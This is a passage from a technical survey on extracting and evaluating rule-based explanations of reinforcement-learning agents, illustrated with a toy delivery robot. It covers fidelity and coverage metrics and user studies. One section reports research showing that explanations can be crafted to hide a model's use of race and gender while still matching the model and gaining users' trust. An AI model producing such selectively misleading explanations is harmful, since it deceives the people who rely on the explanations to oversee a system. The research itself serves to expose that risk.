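| 1 and 2 | 26/26 − 0.5 = 0.50 | 6/6 − 0.5 = 0.50 |

For the general question, line 2 alone scores best, because adding the exception carries a penalty of 0.3 but raises agreement by only 0.15. For the narrower question, the same exception raises agreement by 0.67, so the answer should include both lines. An answer to a specific question can therefore include exceptions that a general summary would omit. But line 2 alone fails the first test for the general question, so the system should add that it is right in 22 of 26 steps.

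The steps for "When do you turn?" must also include some in which the robot does not turn. If they were only the 22 in which it turns, the answer "always" would have perfect agreement.

### When greedy selection works

Thirty rules have over a billion subsets, so a program often can't try them all. A *greedy* program instead repeatedly adds the rule that raises the score most. SP-LIME, which *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) used for comparison, selects explanations this way, favouring ones that are representative and different from each other.

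If the score measures only coverage, the greedy method has a guarantee because coverage has diminishing returns. For example, "forward if not O and C" covers 26 of the robot's steps by itself, but adds only six once "forward if not O and not B" is in the set.

Suppose the best possible choice of k rules covers N steps. At any point, adding all k of those rules would close the gap between the greedy program's coverage and N. At least one of them must therefore close 1/k of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most

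N × (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

This is always below 0.37N, so the greedy program covers at least 63 per cent as many steps as the best choice. With two rules, the guarantee is 75 per cent.

But pure coverage ignores errors. A greedy program covering the robot's 22 turns would pick "turn if O" and stop, leaving four errors. If the score subtracts errors or length, an extra rule can lower it, and the guarantee no longer holds. Exceptions can also break the pattern of diminishing returns. Line 1 adds nothing to a description of when the robot turns until line 2 is present, and then line 1 corrects four steps.

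*Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) gives some evidence for optimising the whole selection. Its method describes how a model recognises a class by selecting a subset of the explanations of individual cases. One competing method kept the features that appeared most often in such explanations. The optimised selection matched the models best on two of the tabular datasets and all three text datasets. Its descriptions of whole classes were still less accurate than the explanations of individual cases.

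### MUSE: naming the features of interest

MUSE, the system introduced in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), lets users guide the selection by listing the features they care about. For example, a doctor studying a model that predicts depression might name exercise and smoking. MUSE then divides the patients by those features and gives separate rules for each group.

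If someone named the parcel as the feature of interest for the delivery robot, an explanation of this kind could be:

- **With a parcel:** turn if there is an obstacle; go forward if there is none.
- **Without a parcel:** charge if the battery is low; turn if it is not low and there is an obstacle; otherwise go forward.

This is exact, and it makes the robot's odd behaviour easy to see, because the battery doesn't appear in the first group at all.

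MUSE starts with candidate conditions that hold in at least 1 per cent of the recorded cases. A set of rules scores higher when it has few conditions, few errors, high coverage and little overlap, and when the features that define a group are not reused in the rules inside it. Because adding a rule can lower the score, the search can also delete and exchange rules. The experiments allowed at most 20 rules and five groups.

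MUSE's search guarantees a score of about a fifth of the best possible one, but this is a weak guarantee because an explanation with no rules easily exceeds that score if the terms have equal weights. To keep the score from becoming negative, MUSE subtracts each penalty from a large constant. An explanation with no rules has no conditions, overlaps or errors to penalize, so it keeps all these constants. The quality of the explanations depends instead on how Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned the weights. They required the rules to cover at least 95 per cent of a validation set and match the model in about 85 per cent of it.

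They also tested whether people could use the explanations. In one study, 33 people each used one of three kinds of rules to answer five questions about a network that predicts depression. In a second, 11 people answered the same questions with MUSE explanations built around the features in each question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered list | 83.7% | 369 s |
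| Ordinary unordered set | 89.2% | 231 s |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 s |
| MUSE, adapted to the question | 98.3% | 78 s |

People answered slowly with the ordered list, which fits the argument that they have to read the earlier rules first, although the explanations also differed in content. Lakkaraju and colleagues marked the answers against the explanation rather than the network, so the study shows that people could follow the rules, but not that the rules described the network correctly. The experimenters also chose the features. Someone choosing their own would have no reason to name the parcel if they didn't suspect that it matters to the delivery robot.

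Each choice of features produces a different set of rules, so consistency is a problem here too. Two explanations that each match a model in 85 per cent of cases can disagree with each other in up to 30 per cent of cases.

### ReasonX: narrowing the question

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) filters the paths of a decision tree, which can be the original model or a surrogate. A user enters the facts they know and any other conditions, and the program keeps the paths consistent with them.

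The introductory example for ReasonX is a cup of water, which is liquid if the room temperature plus the heat from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the user specifies only a room temperature of −10 degrees, ReasonX can answer that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. Someone could similarly ask what the delivery robot does with a low battery and an obstacle, without mentioning a parcel. The answer would be that it turns if it has a parcel and charges if it has none.

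Each state follows exactly one path through a tree, so the rules can't conflict and don't need an order. But if the tree is a surrogate, narrowing the question can change how reliable a path is. Suppose a surrogate for the robot has a path that predicts the robot will always turn at an obstacle. This prediction is right 85 per cent of the time overall, but only 33 per cent when the battery is low.

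State and colleagues point out that fidelity has to be estimated again for the narrower region. For contrastive rules, which describe when the model would give a different outcome, their program samples 10,000 points from the region and checks the original model's output for each. It spreads the points evenly, so common and rare cases count the same. For the robot's low-battery obstacle states, equal weights would give an estimate of 50 per cent instead of 33. The program gives no estimate if the query leaves a category unspecified, and it evaluates every revised query from scratch.

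### PREF-XAI: learning what the user prefers

Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, combine filtering with ranking. Their program learns a large set of rules from a model's decisions and keeps those that cover the case in question and give the model's answer. The user ranks a few of these rules. The program then finds weights that reproduce this ranking and uses them to rank the rest:

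score = weights of the features mentioned + a × support + b × confirmation − c × length

*Support* is the share of all cases in which both the conditions and the outcome hold. *Confirmation* is the share of cases with the outcome that meet the conditions, minus the share of cases without the outcome that meet them. For "turn if O and not B", support is 0.20 and confirmation is 20/22 − 0/78 = 0.91. For "turn if O and C", support is 0.07 and confirmation is 0.32.

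In one example, a network classified a tumour as benign, and the paper lists 15 rules that fit. A simulated user ranked ten of them. The program's ranking of all 15 differed from the user's true ranking only in three swaps of neighbouring rules. It correctly placed first a rule that the user hadn't ranked.

The weights themselves were less accurate. The simulated user put a large weight on length and almost none on confirmation, but the program gave length no weight and confirmation a high one. All the rules had two or three conditions, so the ranking contained little information about length. The learned weights could therefore fail on a case whose rules vary more in length.

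Greco and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, whose preferences had the same mathematical form as the program's score, and left studies with people for later. They suggest having the user rank seven to twelve rules, which is a lot of work for someone who wants a single answer.

They also keep only rules that are never wrong in the data, and call this perfect fidelity. But a rule that fits every recorded case can still be wrong in others, as "if O, turn" would be if the robot's record lacked the exceptions to that rule.

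MUSE, ReasonX and PREF-XAI were all built for classifiers, which assign cases to categories. Their test data include bail decisions, medical records and bank customers. An agent that chooses among a few actions similarly assigns each state to an action, so the methods could in principle run on its recorded steps. But an agent's action also affects which states it meets next, and one rare mistake can end an episode. Results on classifiers don't show whether the selected rules would cover the decisions that matter most to an agent's return.

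### The danger of leaving things out

Ranking rules by how often they apply hides rare behaviour. The robot's five rules apply in 60, 26, 20, 12 and 7 of 100 steps, with some overlap. The first three are about going forward and turning, so someone who saw only those would not learn that the robot charges. Similarly, MUSE's minimum of 1 per cent excludes from the explanation any condition that holds in fewer than 100 of 10,000 recorded steps, even if it triggers an emergency stop.

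PolicyExplainer, the program by Mishra and colleagues, ranks rules in this way for trained agents. It answers "When do you take this action?" with the three leaves of its decision tree that cover the most states. In the paper's walkthrough, a hypothetical user asks when the box-carrying robot picks up a box, and concludes that it does so *only* when it isn't holding one. This is true of the robot, but it doesn't follow from the three rules, because a fourth might describe picking up a box while already holding one. The program does show how many states each explanation covers, which could alert a careful reader that other rules may exist.

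Listeners may often hear "if" as "only if". "I turn if there is an obstacle and my battery is not low" is a true statement about the delivery robot. But a person who hears it as "only if" will expect the robot never to turn when its battery is low, and may be standing in the way when it does.

Omissions can also change whether people trust a system. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, wrote a set of rules for bail decisions that used race and gender, which law students had said such a system should ignore. They then produced explanations of these rules, showed 41 of the students either the original rules or one explanation each, and asked whether the students would trust the system enough to deploy it.

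| What the students saw | Match with the system | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The original rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race and gender | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation without them | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation without them, but with features the students wanted | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is large. The explanations that left out race and gender could still match the system because other features are correlated with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model perfectly while using only a feature that the model ignores.

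The delivery robot could have the same problem. Suppose a light on its side comes on whenever it carries a parcel. The rule "Charge if the battery is low and the light is off" would then be right in every recorded step and could pass all four tests, even though the robot doesn't respond to the light.

Lakkaraju and Bastani made their explanations misleading on purpose, but a system that learns a user's preferences could produce misleading explanations by accident. If a user ranks rules with reasonable-looking features highest, the program will move rules that mention race or gender down the list. A preference for short rules is less risky than a preference for particular features, because it doesn't depend on what the user hopes to find.

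One remedy is to let people ask further questions. When six other students could explore the bail system with MUSE, only one trusted it. The group was very small, and exploring helps only if people think to ask about the right feature. A system can also state what its answer leaves out. The robot could add to its answer about turning, "This covers 20 of my last 22 turns. In the other two, my battery was low and I was carrying a parcel."

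## How are fidelity and coverage measured?

A statement such as "this covers 20 of my last 22 turns" measures how well an answer fits the robot's record. There are several such measures, and the same rules can do well on one and badly on another. Take the delivery robot's simpler list, which ignores the parcel:

1. If B, charge.
2. Else if O, turn.
3. Else forward.

The list matches the robot in 92 of 100 steps, but it is wrong in all eight steps with a low battery and a parcel. Anyone who uses the list to find out what the robot does in that situation will therefore get a false answer.

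### Agreement, precision and recall

The simplest measure of fidelity is *action agreement*:

agreement = steps in which the rules give the agent's action / all steps

A table of the robot's actions against the list's actions shows where the errors are:

| Robot's action | List: forward | List: turn | List: charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 60 | 0 | 6 | 66 |
| turn | 0 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
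| charge | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement is the sum of the diagonal, 60 + 20 + 12 = 92. Each action also has its own precision and recall:

precision = steps in which rules and agent both choose the action / steps in which the rules choose it

recall = steps in which rules and agent both choose the action / steps in which the agent chooses it

F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

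| Action | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 60/60 = 1.00 | 60/66 = 0.91 | 0.95 |
| turn | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/22 = 0.91 | 0.95 |
| charge | 12/20 = 0.60 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 0.75 |

When the list gives "charge", it is wrong two times in five. The precision for charging makes this clear, but it is hard to see in the overall figure. The average F1 over the three actions is 0.88. "Always go forward" agrees with the robot in 66 of 100 steps, but its average F1 is only 0.27 because its F1 for turning and charging is zero.

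Rules can match most of an agent's choices even if they never produce one of its actions. In *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024) trained three neural networks to play Wumpus World, a small grid game in which a player searches for gold among pits and a monster and can shoot one arrow. They wrote a fourth player by hand as a logic program. They then fitted a decision tree to each player's choices and turned the trees into rules. Each tree matched about 70 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Three of the four rule sets have no rule for shooting, so their recall for that action is zero. The researchers explain that shooting was too rare to be the most common action in any leaf of the logic program's tree.

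The logic program also shows that the learner doesn't always cause low agreement. The program already consists of rules, yet the tree fitted to it matched only about 70 per cent of its choices. The program stores which squares it has visited and which ones may be dangerous, while the tree had access only to what the program perceived at that moment.

Missing predicates limit agreement in the same way. With the existing predicates, rules reach the highest possible agreement on the record when they give each description its most common action, as in the earlier example without the parcel predicate. If the rules are already close to that limit, only better predicates will raise agreement much further.

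### Numbers and probabilities

When actions are numbers, the usual measure is the mean squared error:

squared error = average of (rules' action − agent's action)²

Measuring fidelity by squared error can favour an action that the agent would never take. Suppose the delivery robot avoids obstacles by steering hard left (−1) half the time and hard right (+1) the other half, for reasons that the predicates don't capture. A rule that always steers hard right is exact half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so its mean squared error is 2. A rule that steers straight ahead (0) is always off by 1, so its mean squared error is only 1, but it drives the robot into the obstacle.

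The error is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the agent's actions vary. If the robot's speed varies between 0 and 2 metres per second, a squared error of 0.01 is small. If its speed stays between 1.4 and 1.6, a rule that always gave the average speed would do at least as well.

When an agent chooses actions at random, fidelity depends on what the rules are meant to match. If an agent goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, the rule "go left" always matches its most probable action but matches only 60 per cent of the actions it takes. Garrido-Merchán measures disagreement with the most probable action. Liu and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the agent's and the surrogate's action probabilities when extracting the surrogate, but report the plain rate of agreement.

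Comparisons of return also depend on whether the network samples its actions according to their probabilities or always takes the most probable one. In the key-and-door puzzle, Garrido-Merchán's edited rules earned on average 0.10 more than the networks stopped early when those networks sampled their actions, and 0.57 more when they always took the most probable one.

### Which steps count

The simpler list's agreement with the robot depends heavily on which steps go into the average:

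| Steps or states in the average | Agreement |
|---|---|
| all 100 steps of the robot | 92% |
| the eight states, counted equally | 75% |
| steps with a low battery | 60% |
| steps with a low battery and a parcel | 0% |

The first figure suits someone who watches the robot on an ordinary day and wants to know how often the rule list will predict what it does. Counting states equally gives more weight to rare emergencies, but may also include states that never occur. A single figure for the whole list can't show whether every answer taken from it is reliable, because that depends on the agreement over the steps each question is about.

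All four figures use the states the robot reaches under its own policy. If the list controlled the robot, the mix of states would change, since a robot that always charges when its battery is low would probably have a low battery less often. The table of the robot's policy doesn't contain enough information to calculate agreement for that new mix. As the second section showed, such a change can lower the agreement of faulty rules from 88 to 40 per cent.

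The record can also mix different versions of the agent. *AutoDOViz* (Weidele, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that lets data scientists train agents and inspect rules extracted from the agents' behaviour. The user chooses which of up to 20 episodes to extract the rules from. Using more episodes makes the extraction more accurate, but the early ones may not represent the final agent. Rules that fit such a record well may therefore describe a blend of earlier policies rather than the one in use.

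For his mathematical results, Garrido-Merchán weights each state s by its *discounted visits*:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in s at step t)

These weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, a visit at step 100 counts about 37 per cent as much as one at the start. The return discounts later rewards in the same way, so this weighting makes it possible to convert errors in the rules into lost return.

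### Return relative to the agent

A surrogate's return is usually reported as a difference from the agent's return or as a share of it. Shares are misleading when returns are negative. On Acrobot, the two-part arm, Garrido-Merchán's shortest lists scored −87.2 and the networks −84.3. Dividing one by the other gives 103 per cent, although the lists did worse. A safer formula uses random actions as the zero point:

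relative return = (rules − random) / (agent − random)

Higher agreement with the agent doesn't reliably bring a surrogate a higher return. Liu and colleagues compared five surrogates of an agent that commands eight soldiers against eight others in StarCraft II. The last three rows use their own extraction method. Support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models are not rule sets, but the same measures apply.

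| Surrogate | Agreement | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| DAgger tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The VIPER tree and the support vector machine differ by less than half a percentage point in agreement, but one almost never won and the other won nearly four games in five. The surrogate with the highest agreement won fewer than a quarter of its games. Liu and colleagues also average agreement and rescaled reward into one score. A faithful surrogate that plays badly can get the same score as an unfaithful one that plays well, so it is better to report the two measures separately.

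In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, a rule list can agree closely with the network and still perform much worse. With each measurement split into two bins, Garrido-Merchán's list of nine rules agreed with the network in about 90 per cent of held-out states but had a return of only about 210, compared with the network's 490. Going from three bins to four raised agreement but lowered the return.

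Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If every wrong action dropped the pole and errors were independent, an error rate of 1 per cent would let fewer than one episode in a hundred last 500 steps. But the next few actions can correct most errors, so a rule list can still balance the pole when a few per cent of its actions are wrong. Performance therefore depends on whether the errors fall where a correction is still possible, while agreement counts all errors the same.

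### The worst-case bound

The third section mentioned Garrido-Merchán's limit on how much return the rules can lose:

loss of return ≤ 2 × R × disagreement / (1 − γ)²

where R is again the largest possible reward in one step, and the disagreement is the share of the agent's discounted visits in which the rules give a different action.

The bound is the discounted number of disagreements multiplied by the largest possible loss from each. At γ = 0.99, the discounted steps of an endless run add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so if the rules disagree with the policy in 8 per cent of them, the discounted number of disagreements is 8. Each disagreement could at worst lower the return from its maximum of 100R to its minimum of −100R, a loss of 200R. The bound is therefore 8 × 200R = 1,600R.

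Two policies cannot differ by more than 200R, so the bound gives no information about the delivery robot's simpler list. At this discount factor, the bound is useful only when the rules disagree in fewer than 1 per cent of steps.

### Weighing each disagreement by its cost

The bound is loose because it treats every disagreement as a catastrophe. Garrido-Merchán replaces this assumption with the cost of each disagreement. The cost comes from the *advantage* of the agent's action:

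A(s) = (return from taking the agent's action in s and following the rules afterwards) − (return from following the rules from s onwards)

If the rules and the agent choose the same action in s, the advantage is zero, because the two terms are the same.

To get from these advantages to the total difference in return, imagine a policy that follows the agent for k steps and the rules from then on. With k = 0, this is simply the rules. As k grows, it becomes the agent. Raising k by one changes a single decision, which changes the return by the advantage in the state reached at that point, discounted by γᵏ. Adding up all these changes gives an exact formula:

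agent's return − rules' return = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) × A(s)

The sum needs to include only the states where the two disagree. Ignoring the signs of the advantages gives what Garrido-Merchán calls a certificate:

size of the difference ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) × |A(s)|

The simpler list chooses a different action from the delivery robot in two states. Suppose the discounted visits match the robot's table, so d is 0.06 with a low battery and a parcel, and 0.02 when there is also an obstacle. Suppose also that the robot's own action has an advantage of 0.5 in the first state and 2 in the second. Then the list loses 100 × (0.06 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 2) = 7, and the certificate is also 7. If the largest reward is 10, the worst-case bound is 16,000.

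The certificate is exact here because both advantages have the same sign. If carrying on with a low battery is instead a mistake, so that the advantage in the first state is −0.5, the list loses only 100 × (−0.03 + 0.04) = 1, but the certificate stays at 7. A one-sided version of the formula, which drops the negative terms, gives a bound of 4.

Garrido-Merchán calculated both limits for his key-and-door lists. The figures are averages over the middle half of 15 repetitions:

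| Lists extracted from | Disagreement | Worst-case bound | Certificate | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| well-trained networks | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| networks stopped early, before editing | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| networks stopped early, after editing | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

For the well-trained networks, the certificate was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the worst-case bound. It equalled the actual difference because the rules' action was at least as good as the network's in every state where they disagreed. The rules earned more reward on average than the network's most probable actions in all three rows, so these differences are gains. In the second row, some disagreements raised the rules' reward and others lowered it, and the certificate was about twice the actual difference.

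The certificate is less useful as a guarantee than it appears from these figures. Calculating it requires the rules' return from every state, which here meant solving equations for 16,944 states. Anyone who can do that can also calculate both policies' returns and subtract them. The terms of the sum are more useful than the total because they show which disagreements reduce the return most, and a developer could repair those first.

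However, as with VIPER's weighting, a disagreement that loses little reward can still make an explanation misleading. The simpler list could have an excellent certificate and still be wrong about what the policy does when the battery is low and there is a parcel.

### The CartPole comparison

CartPole's states are continuous, so they can't be listed to calculate the exact return. Garrido-Merchán instead estimated it by running each policy for 300 episodes from the same starting conditions. The CART and VIPER trees' lead over his ordered lists, reported in the second section, held for all 15 networks and would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0004 after correcting for multiple comparisons).

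On average, the lists scored more than 75 points below the trees, but the gap varied widely between settings. The average covers six levels of detail, including the nine-rule lists that scored about 210. The lists averaged 473 with three bins per measurement and 480 with twelve. No policy can score more than 500, so the trees can't have been far ahead at those settings. Someone willing to read 34 rules would lose much less than the average gap by choosing a list over a tree.

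The lists' deficits were smaller on Acrobot, but the trees were again ahead for all 15 networks, and Garrido-Merchán's confidence intervals exclude zero. He calls this a match, though a small but consistent loss is a better description.

The VIPER result is for an adapted version of the algorithm. The original weights states by their Q-values, which these networks don't provide, so the adapted version uses the gap between the scores of the two most likely actions.

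### Coverage of a rule and of a set

Coverage has one formula for a single rule and another for a set:

coverage of a rule = steps in which its conditions hold / all steps

coverage of a set = steps in which the conditions of at least one rule hold / all steps

Adding up the coverage of individual rules doesn't give the coverage of the set. The delivery robot's five unordered rules together cover all 100 steps, but their individual counts add up to 125 because some steps satisfy two rules.

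In an ordered list, a rule's conditions can hold in steps that an earlier line has already decided. For the robot's exact list, the two counts are:

| Line | Conditions hold | Line decides |
|---|---|---|
| If B and not C, charge | 12 | 12 |
| Else if O, turn | 26 | 22 |
| Else forward | 100 | 66 |

The second count adds up to 100 and shows how much of the behaviour each rule explains. Weidele and colleagues' program builds its rules this way, with each new rule covering steps that the earlier ones left unexplained. It displays each rule's coverage next to a map of the whole set.

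### What a default rule hides

A default rule has no conditions, so it raises the coverage of any set to 100 per cent. Take a list that contains only "if B and not C, charge" and a default of going forward. Without the default it covers 12 of 100 steps and is right in all of them. With the default it covers everything, and its agreement is

agreement = coverage × precision + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of the default

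where coverage and precision refer to the rules without the default. For this list, that is 0.12 × 1.00 + 0.88 × 0.75 = 0.78. A report of "100 per cent coverage and 78 per cent agreement" would conceal that the one real rule is perfect and that the list has nothing specific to offer about the other 88 steps. All of Garrido-Merchán's lists end with a default, so their total coverage is uninformative. The share of steps that the default decides would be a better figure to report.

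An *uncovered state* is one in which no rule applies. If someone deletes "turn if O and C" from the robot's five rules, the state with a low battery, an obstacle and a parcel is uncovered. This is one of the eight states, but it occurs in only two of the 100 recorded steps. A system without a default can report that it has no rule for this state. With a default of going forward, it would predict that the robot drives at the obstacle. Rules that cover every recorded step may still leave states uncovered if those states aren't in the record.

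*Duplicated conditions* are the opposite problem, where the same conditions appear under two different actions. This happened with "low battery and obstacle" when there was no predicate for a parcel.

Counting exact duplicates works for detecting conflicts if every rule mentions every predicate, but shorter rules can conflict without being duplicates. For example, "turn if O" and "charge if B and not C" have no condition in common, yet they apply together in 4 of 100 steps. For such rules, a better measure is the number of steps in which rules with different actions apply together.

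### Activation rate

Veronese and colleagues propose four measures for the logical rules they extract from trained agents, including the warehouse robots described earlier. The *activation rate* of a rule is

activation rate = steps in which the agent takes the rule's action and the rule's conditions hold / steps in which the agent takes that action

For an action with several rules, the conditions of at least one of them have to hold. They describe the measure as showing both the relevance and the precision of a rule. But the formula ignores every step in which the rule applies and the agent does something else, so it measures recall and not precision. Here are three possible rules for when the delivery robot turns:

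| Rule | Activation rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| turn if O and not B | 20/22 = 0.91 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| turn if O | 22/22 = 1.00 | 22/26 = 0.85 |
| turn (no conditions) | 22/22 = 1.00 | 22/100 = 0.22 |

The only rule that is always true gets the lowest activation rate. Three rules without conditions, one for each action, would all get the highest possible rate but explain nothing. The learning procedure partly protects against this because its examples list the actions that the agent did not take. But the activation rate can't show whether that protection worked.

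Veronese and colleagues say the rate for a whole rule set can be calculated by adding up the rates of either the actions or the single rules. This total can exceed 1. For the robot's exact rules, the actions' rates add up to 3. The two sums can also differ. The two rules for turning have rates of 0.91 and 0.32, which add up to 1.23, while turning as an action has a rate of 1. Weighting each action's rate by how often the agent takes it would avoid both problems and give the share of steps in which some rule supports the agent's action.

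In the warehouse, the rate for the whole rule set rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end. The rules accounted for at most about 30 per cent of the robots' actions, whether this rate is a sum or a weighted average, because a weighted average can't exceed the sum.

The rate for loading a shelf rose strongly, while the rates for moving and turning stayed low and nearly constant. Veronese and colleagues suggest that this is because loading has a single clear purpose, whereas a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns. In a second task, where agents move directly in their chosen direction, the rates for movement were much higher, which supports this explanation.

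They also tested the rules from the small warehouse on recordings from harder versions, with 80 shelves instead of 32, one requested shelf at a time instead of two, or both. The activation rate generally fell, especially in the larger warehouses, but stayed high for loading. They conclude that the loading rules are good candidates for transfer. Supporting that conclusion requires checking precision too, because a rule that prescribed loading far too often in the new warehouse would have just as high an activation rate.

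### Feature coverage

*Feature coverage* is about the predicates in the rules and has nothing to do with how many states the rules cover:

feature coverage = conditions that use the feature / all conditions in the rules

The delivery robot's five unordered rules contain ten conditions, of which four involve the obstacle, three the battery and three the parcel. In its three-line list, each appears once. The feature coverage of the obstacle is therefore 40 per cent in the unordered rules and 33 per cent in the list, although both describe the same policy. The measure depends on the wording of the rules, and it gives a condition in a rarely used rule the same weight as one in a rule that is used constantly.

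In the warehouse, the feature coverage of requested shelves rose during training, while that of delivery points fell from 25 to 20 per cent. In a more direct test, Veronese and colleagues randomly changed one kind of fact in the recorded states, such as what a robot was carrying, and measured the activation rate again. The rate fell most when they changed what the robot carried or the location of the requested shelves. It fell least when they changed the other robot's position, so they suggest leaving that predicate out.

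This test shows which facts the rules depend on, but the agent may depend on others. Since the rules missed at least 70 per cent of the robots' actions, the other robot's position could matter in many of the decisions the rules don't explain. Changing the same facts in the agent's input would show whether the agent depends on them.

### Syntactic and semantic distance

The last two measures compare one rule set with another. The *syntactic distance* compares the rules as written, separately for each action:

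syntactic distance = 1 − (rule bodies that appear in both sets / distinct rule bodies in either set)

Suppose one rule set has the robot turn if "O and not B" or "O and C" holds, and another has it turn if "O and not B" or "B, O and C" holds. The robot turns in the same situations under both sets, but they share only one of three distinct rule bodies, so the distance between them is 0.67.

Syntactic distance counts only identical rule bodies as matches, so a single extra condition can make similar rules count as completely different. In the Wumpus World study, eight of the logic program's nine rules include the condition that the player has not just hit a wall. None of the rules for one of the neural players include this condition, so the two sets have no body in common and their syntactic distance is 1 for every action. Pawlicki and colleagues use a looser comparison, in which two rules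 match if they share at least 60 per cent of their distinct conditions. By that standard, five of the neural player's twelve rules match a rule in the logic program.

The *semantic distance* compares the actions that two sets give in the same state:

semantic distance = 1 − (actions that both sets give / actions that at least one set gives)

One then averages this distance over many states. If each set gives exactly one action per state, the average is the rate of disagreement. The distance between the delivery robot's exact list and the simpler one is 0.08 over the robot's steps and 0.25 over the eight states.

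For the two warehouse robots, the syntactic distance hardly fell during training, while the semantic distance fell for every action except turning right. Veronese and colleagues interpret this as the two cooperating robots coming to behave alike. The result was less expected in the second task, where two agents defend a target against an opponent. The defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the opponent's. Veronese and colleagues think the defenders divided the work, each guarding a different place.

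That is plausible, but the rule learner also contributes to the distances. When rules capture only part of an agent's behaviour, two recordings of the same agent could produce quite different rule sets. Learning rules from two recordings of one defender and measuring the distance between the resulting sets would show how much of the difference between the two defenders comes from their behaviour.

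## Can people read and use the rules?

A program can calculate fidelity and coverage from recorded steps, but readability depends on the reader. Researchers usually estimate readability by counting things such as the rules, the conditions in each rule, the distinct features, the steps in which several rules apply at once, or all the numbers in the model. Counting is easy, but only a test with people can show whether they understand the rules and can use them.

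### When the counts disagree

The delivery robot has two exact descriptions, the unordered set of five rules and the three-line list. They compare as follows:

| Count | Unordered set | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 5 | 3 |
| Conditions | 10 | 3 |
| Conditions per rule | 2 | 1 |
| Distinct features | 3 | 3 |
| Steps in 100 where the conditions of several rules hold | 25 | 34 |
| Steps in 100 where those rules prescribe different actions | 0 | 34 |

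The list is more readable when judged by size, but the set is more readable when judged by overlap, because a reader never has to work out which of two rules takes precedence. The number of rules also depends on the layout, since merging the set's rules for each action into one statement cuts the count from five to three without removing any conditions.

Whether the list or the set is easier to use depends on what the reader wants to know. To predict the robot's next action, a reader can check conditions from the top until a rule applies. This takes an average of 2.1 checks with the list and 4.4 with the set, weighted by how often the robot is in each state. To find out when the robot turns, a reader of the set needs only its two rules for turning, while a reader of the list has to combine line 2 with the exception in line 1.

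Parameter counts don't reflect how hard a condition is to check. *ORCAID* measures the size of a rule set by adding up the weights in the conditions, the number of times the rules use a condition, and the numbers in the formulas for the actions. In its worked example, the two rules for Mountain Car have a size of 5 + 6 + 5 = 16. The robot's rules, merged into one statement per action, have three conditions with one weight each, use them ten times and have three constant actions, so their size is also 3 + 10 + 3 = 16. Yet the robot's rules need only yes-or-no checks, while the Mountain Car rules need multiplication.

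*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) estimates a policy's *simulatability* without human readers. Simulatability is how well a person can work out the policy's action from the state. The estimates led to conclusions similar to those of user studies. No type of policy had the best balance of readability and performance on every task, so a developer can't assume that trees or lists are the right choice.

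### What a test can measure

Studies with people measure whether participants can predict the agent's next action, whether they can answer other questions about it correctly, and how they rate the explanation or the agent. A good rating doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, so some studies measure them separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people that measured whether they could identify the cause of an agent's failure, how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the agent and how much mental effort the task took. For *xSRL* (2024), 270 people answered questions about what an agent would probably do and about its main reason for an action, such as reaching the goal, avoiding a dangerous area or responding to an attack.

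The wording of a prediction question also affects what it measures. In the study for *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants were asked what the agent would do next according to the explanation. A person can answer that correctly even if the explanation is false. For example, someone who reads the delivery robot's simpler list correctly will predict that the robot charges when it has a low battery and a parcel, but it never charges in that situation. To find out whether people understand the agent, researchers have to compare their answers with what the agent actually does.

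### Predicting the next action

The most direct test is to show people a state and an explanation and have them predict what happens next. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports such a test with driving policies, in which people worked out a car's acceleration and lane changes in three situations for each of three models: a decision tree, a paragraph of text and a neural network. They found the tree and the paragraph easier to simulate and quicker to check than the network, and rated them more interpretable. Information about the driving situation seemed to make people faster with the network but not with the tree or the paragraph, possibly because those were already quick to read.

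A neural network is a weak baseline for testing whether people can use rules. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave participants a simplified network as a worksheet, because a real pole-balancing network was exceptionally complicated even without a hidden layer. If people do better with rules on such a test, it shows that they find rules easier than arithmetic with weights, which few would doubt. It doesn't help a developer choose between a rule list, a tree and an unordered rule set.

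In a newer study, for *ReShap* (2026), 50 people tried to work out which action a decision tree would choose in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The study recorded their accuracy, response time and, after four trials, their trust on a five-point scale. Everyone saw the same tree, so the study measures how well people follow that tree but not whether another format would be easier. The tree also plays better than the network it imitates, so the two must sometimes act differently, and someone who reads the tree perfectly could still mispredict the network.

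### Answering questions about a team of robots

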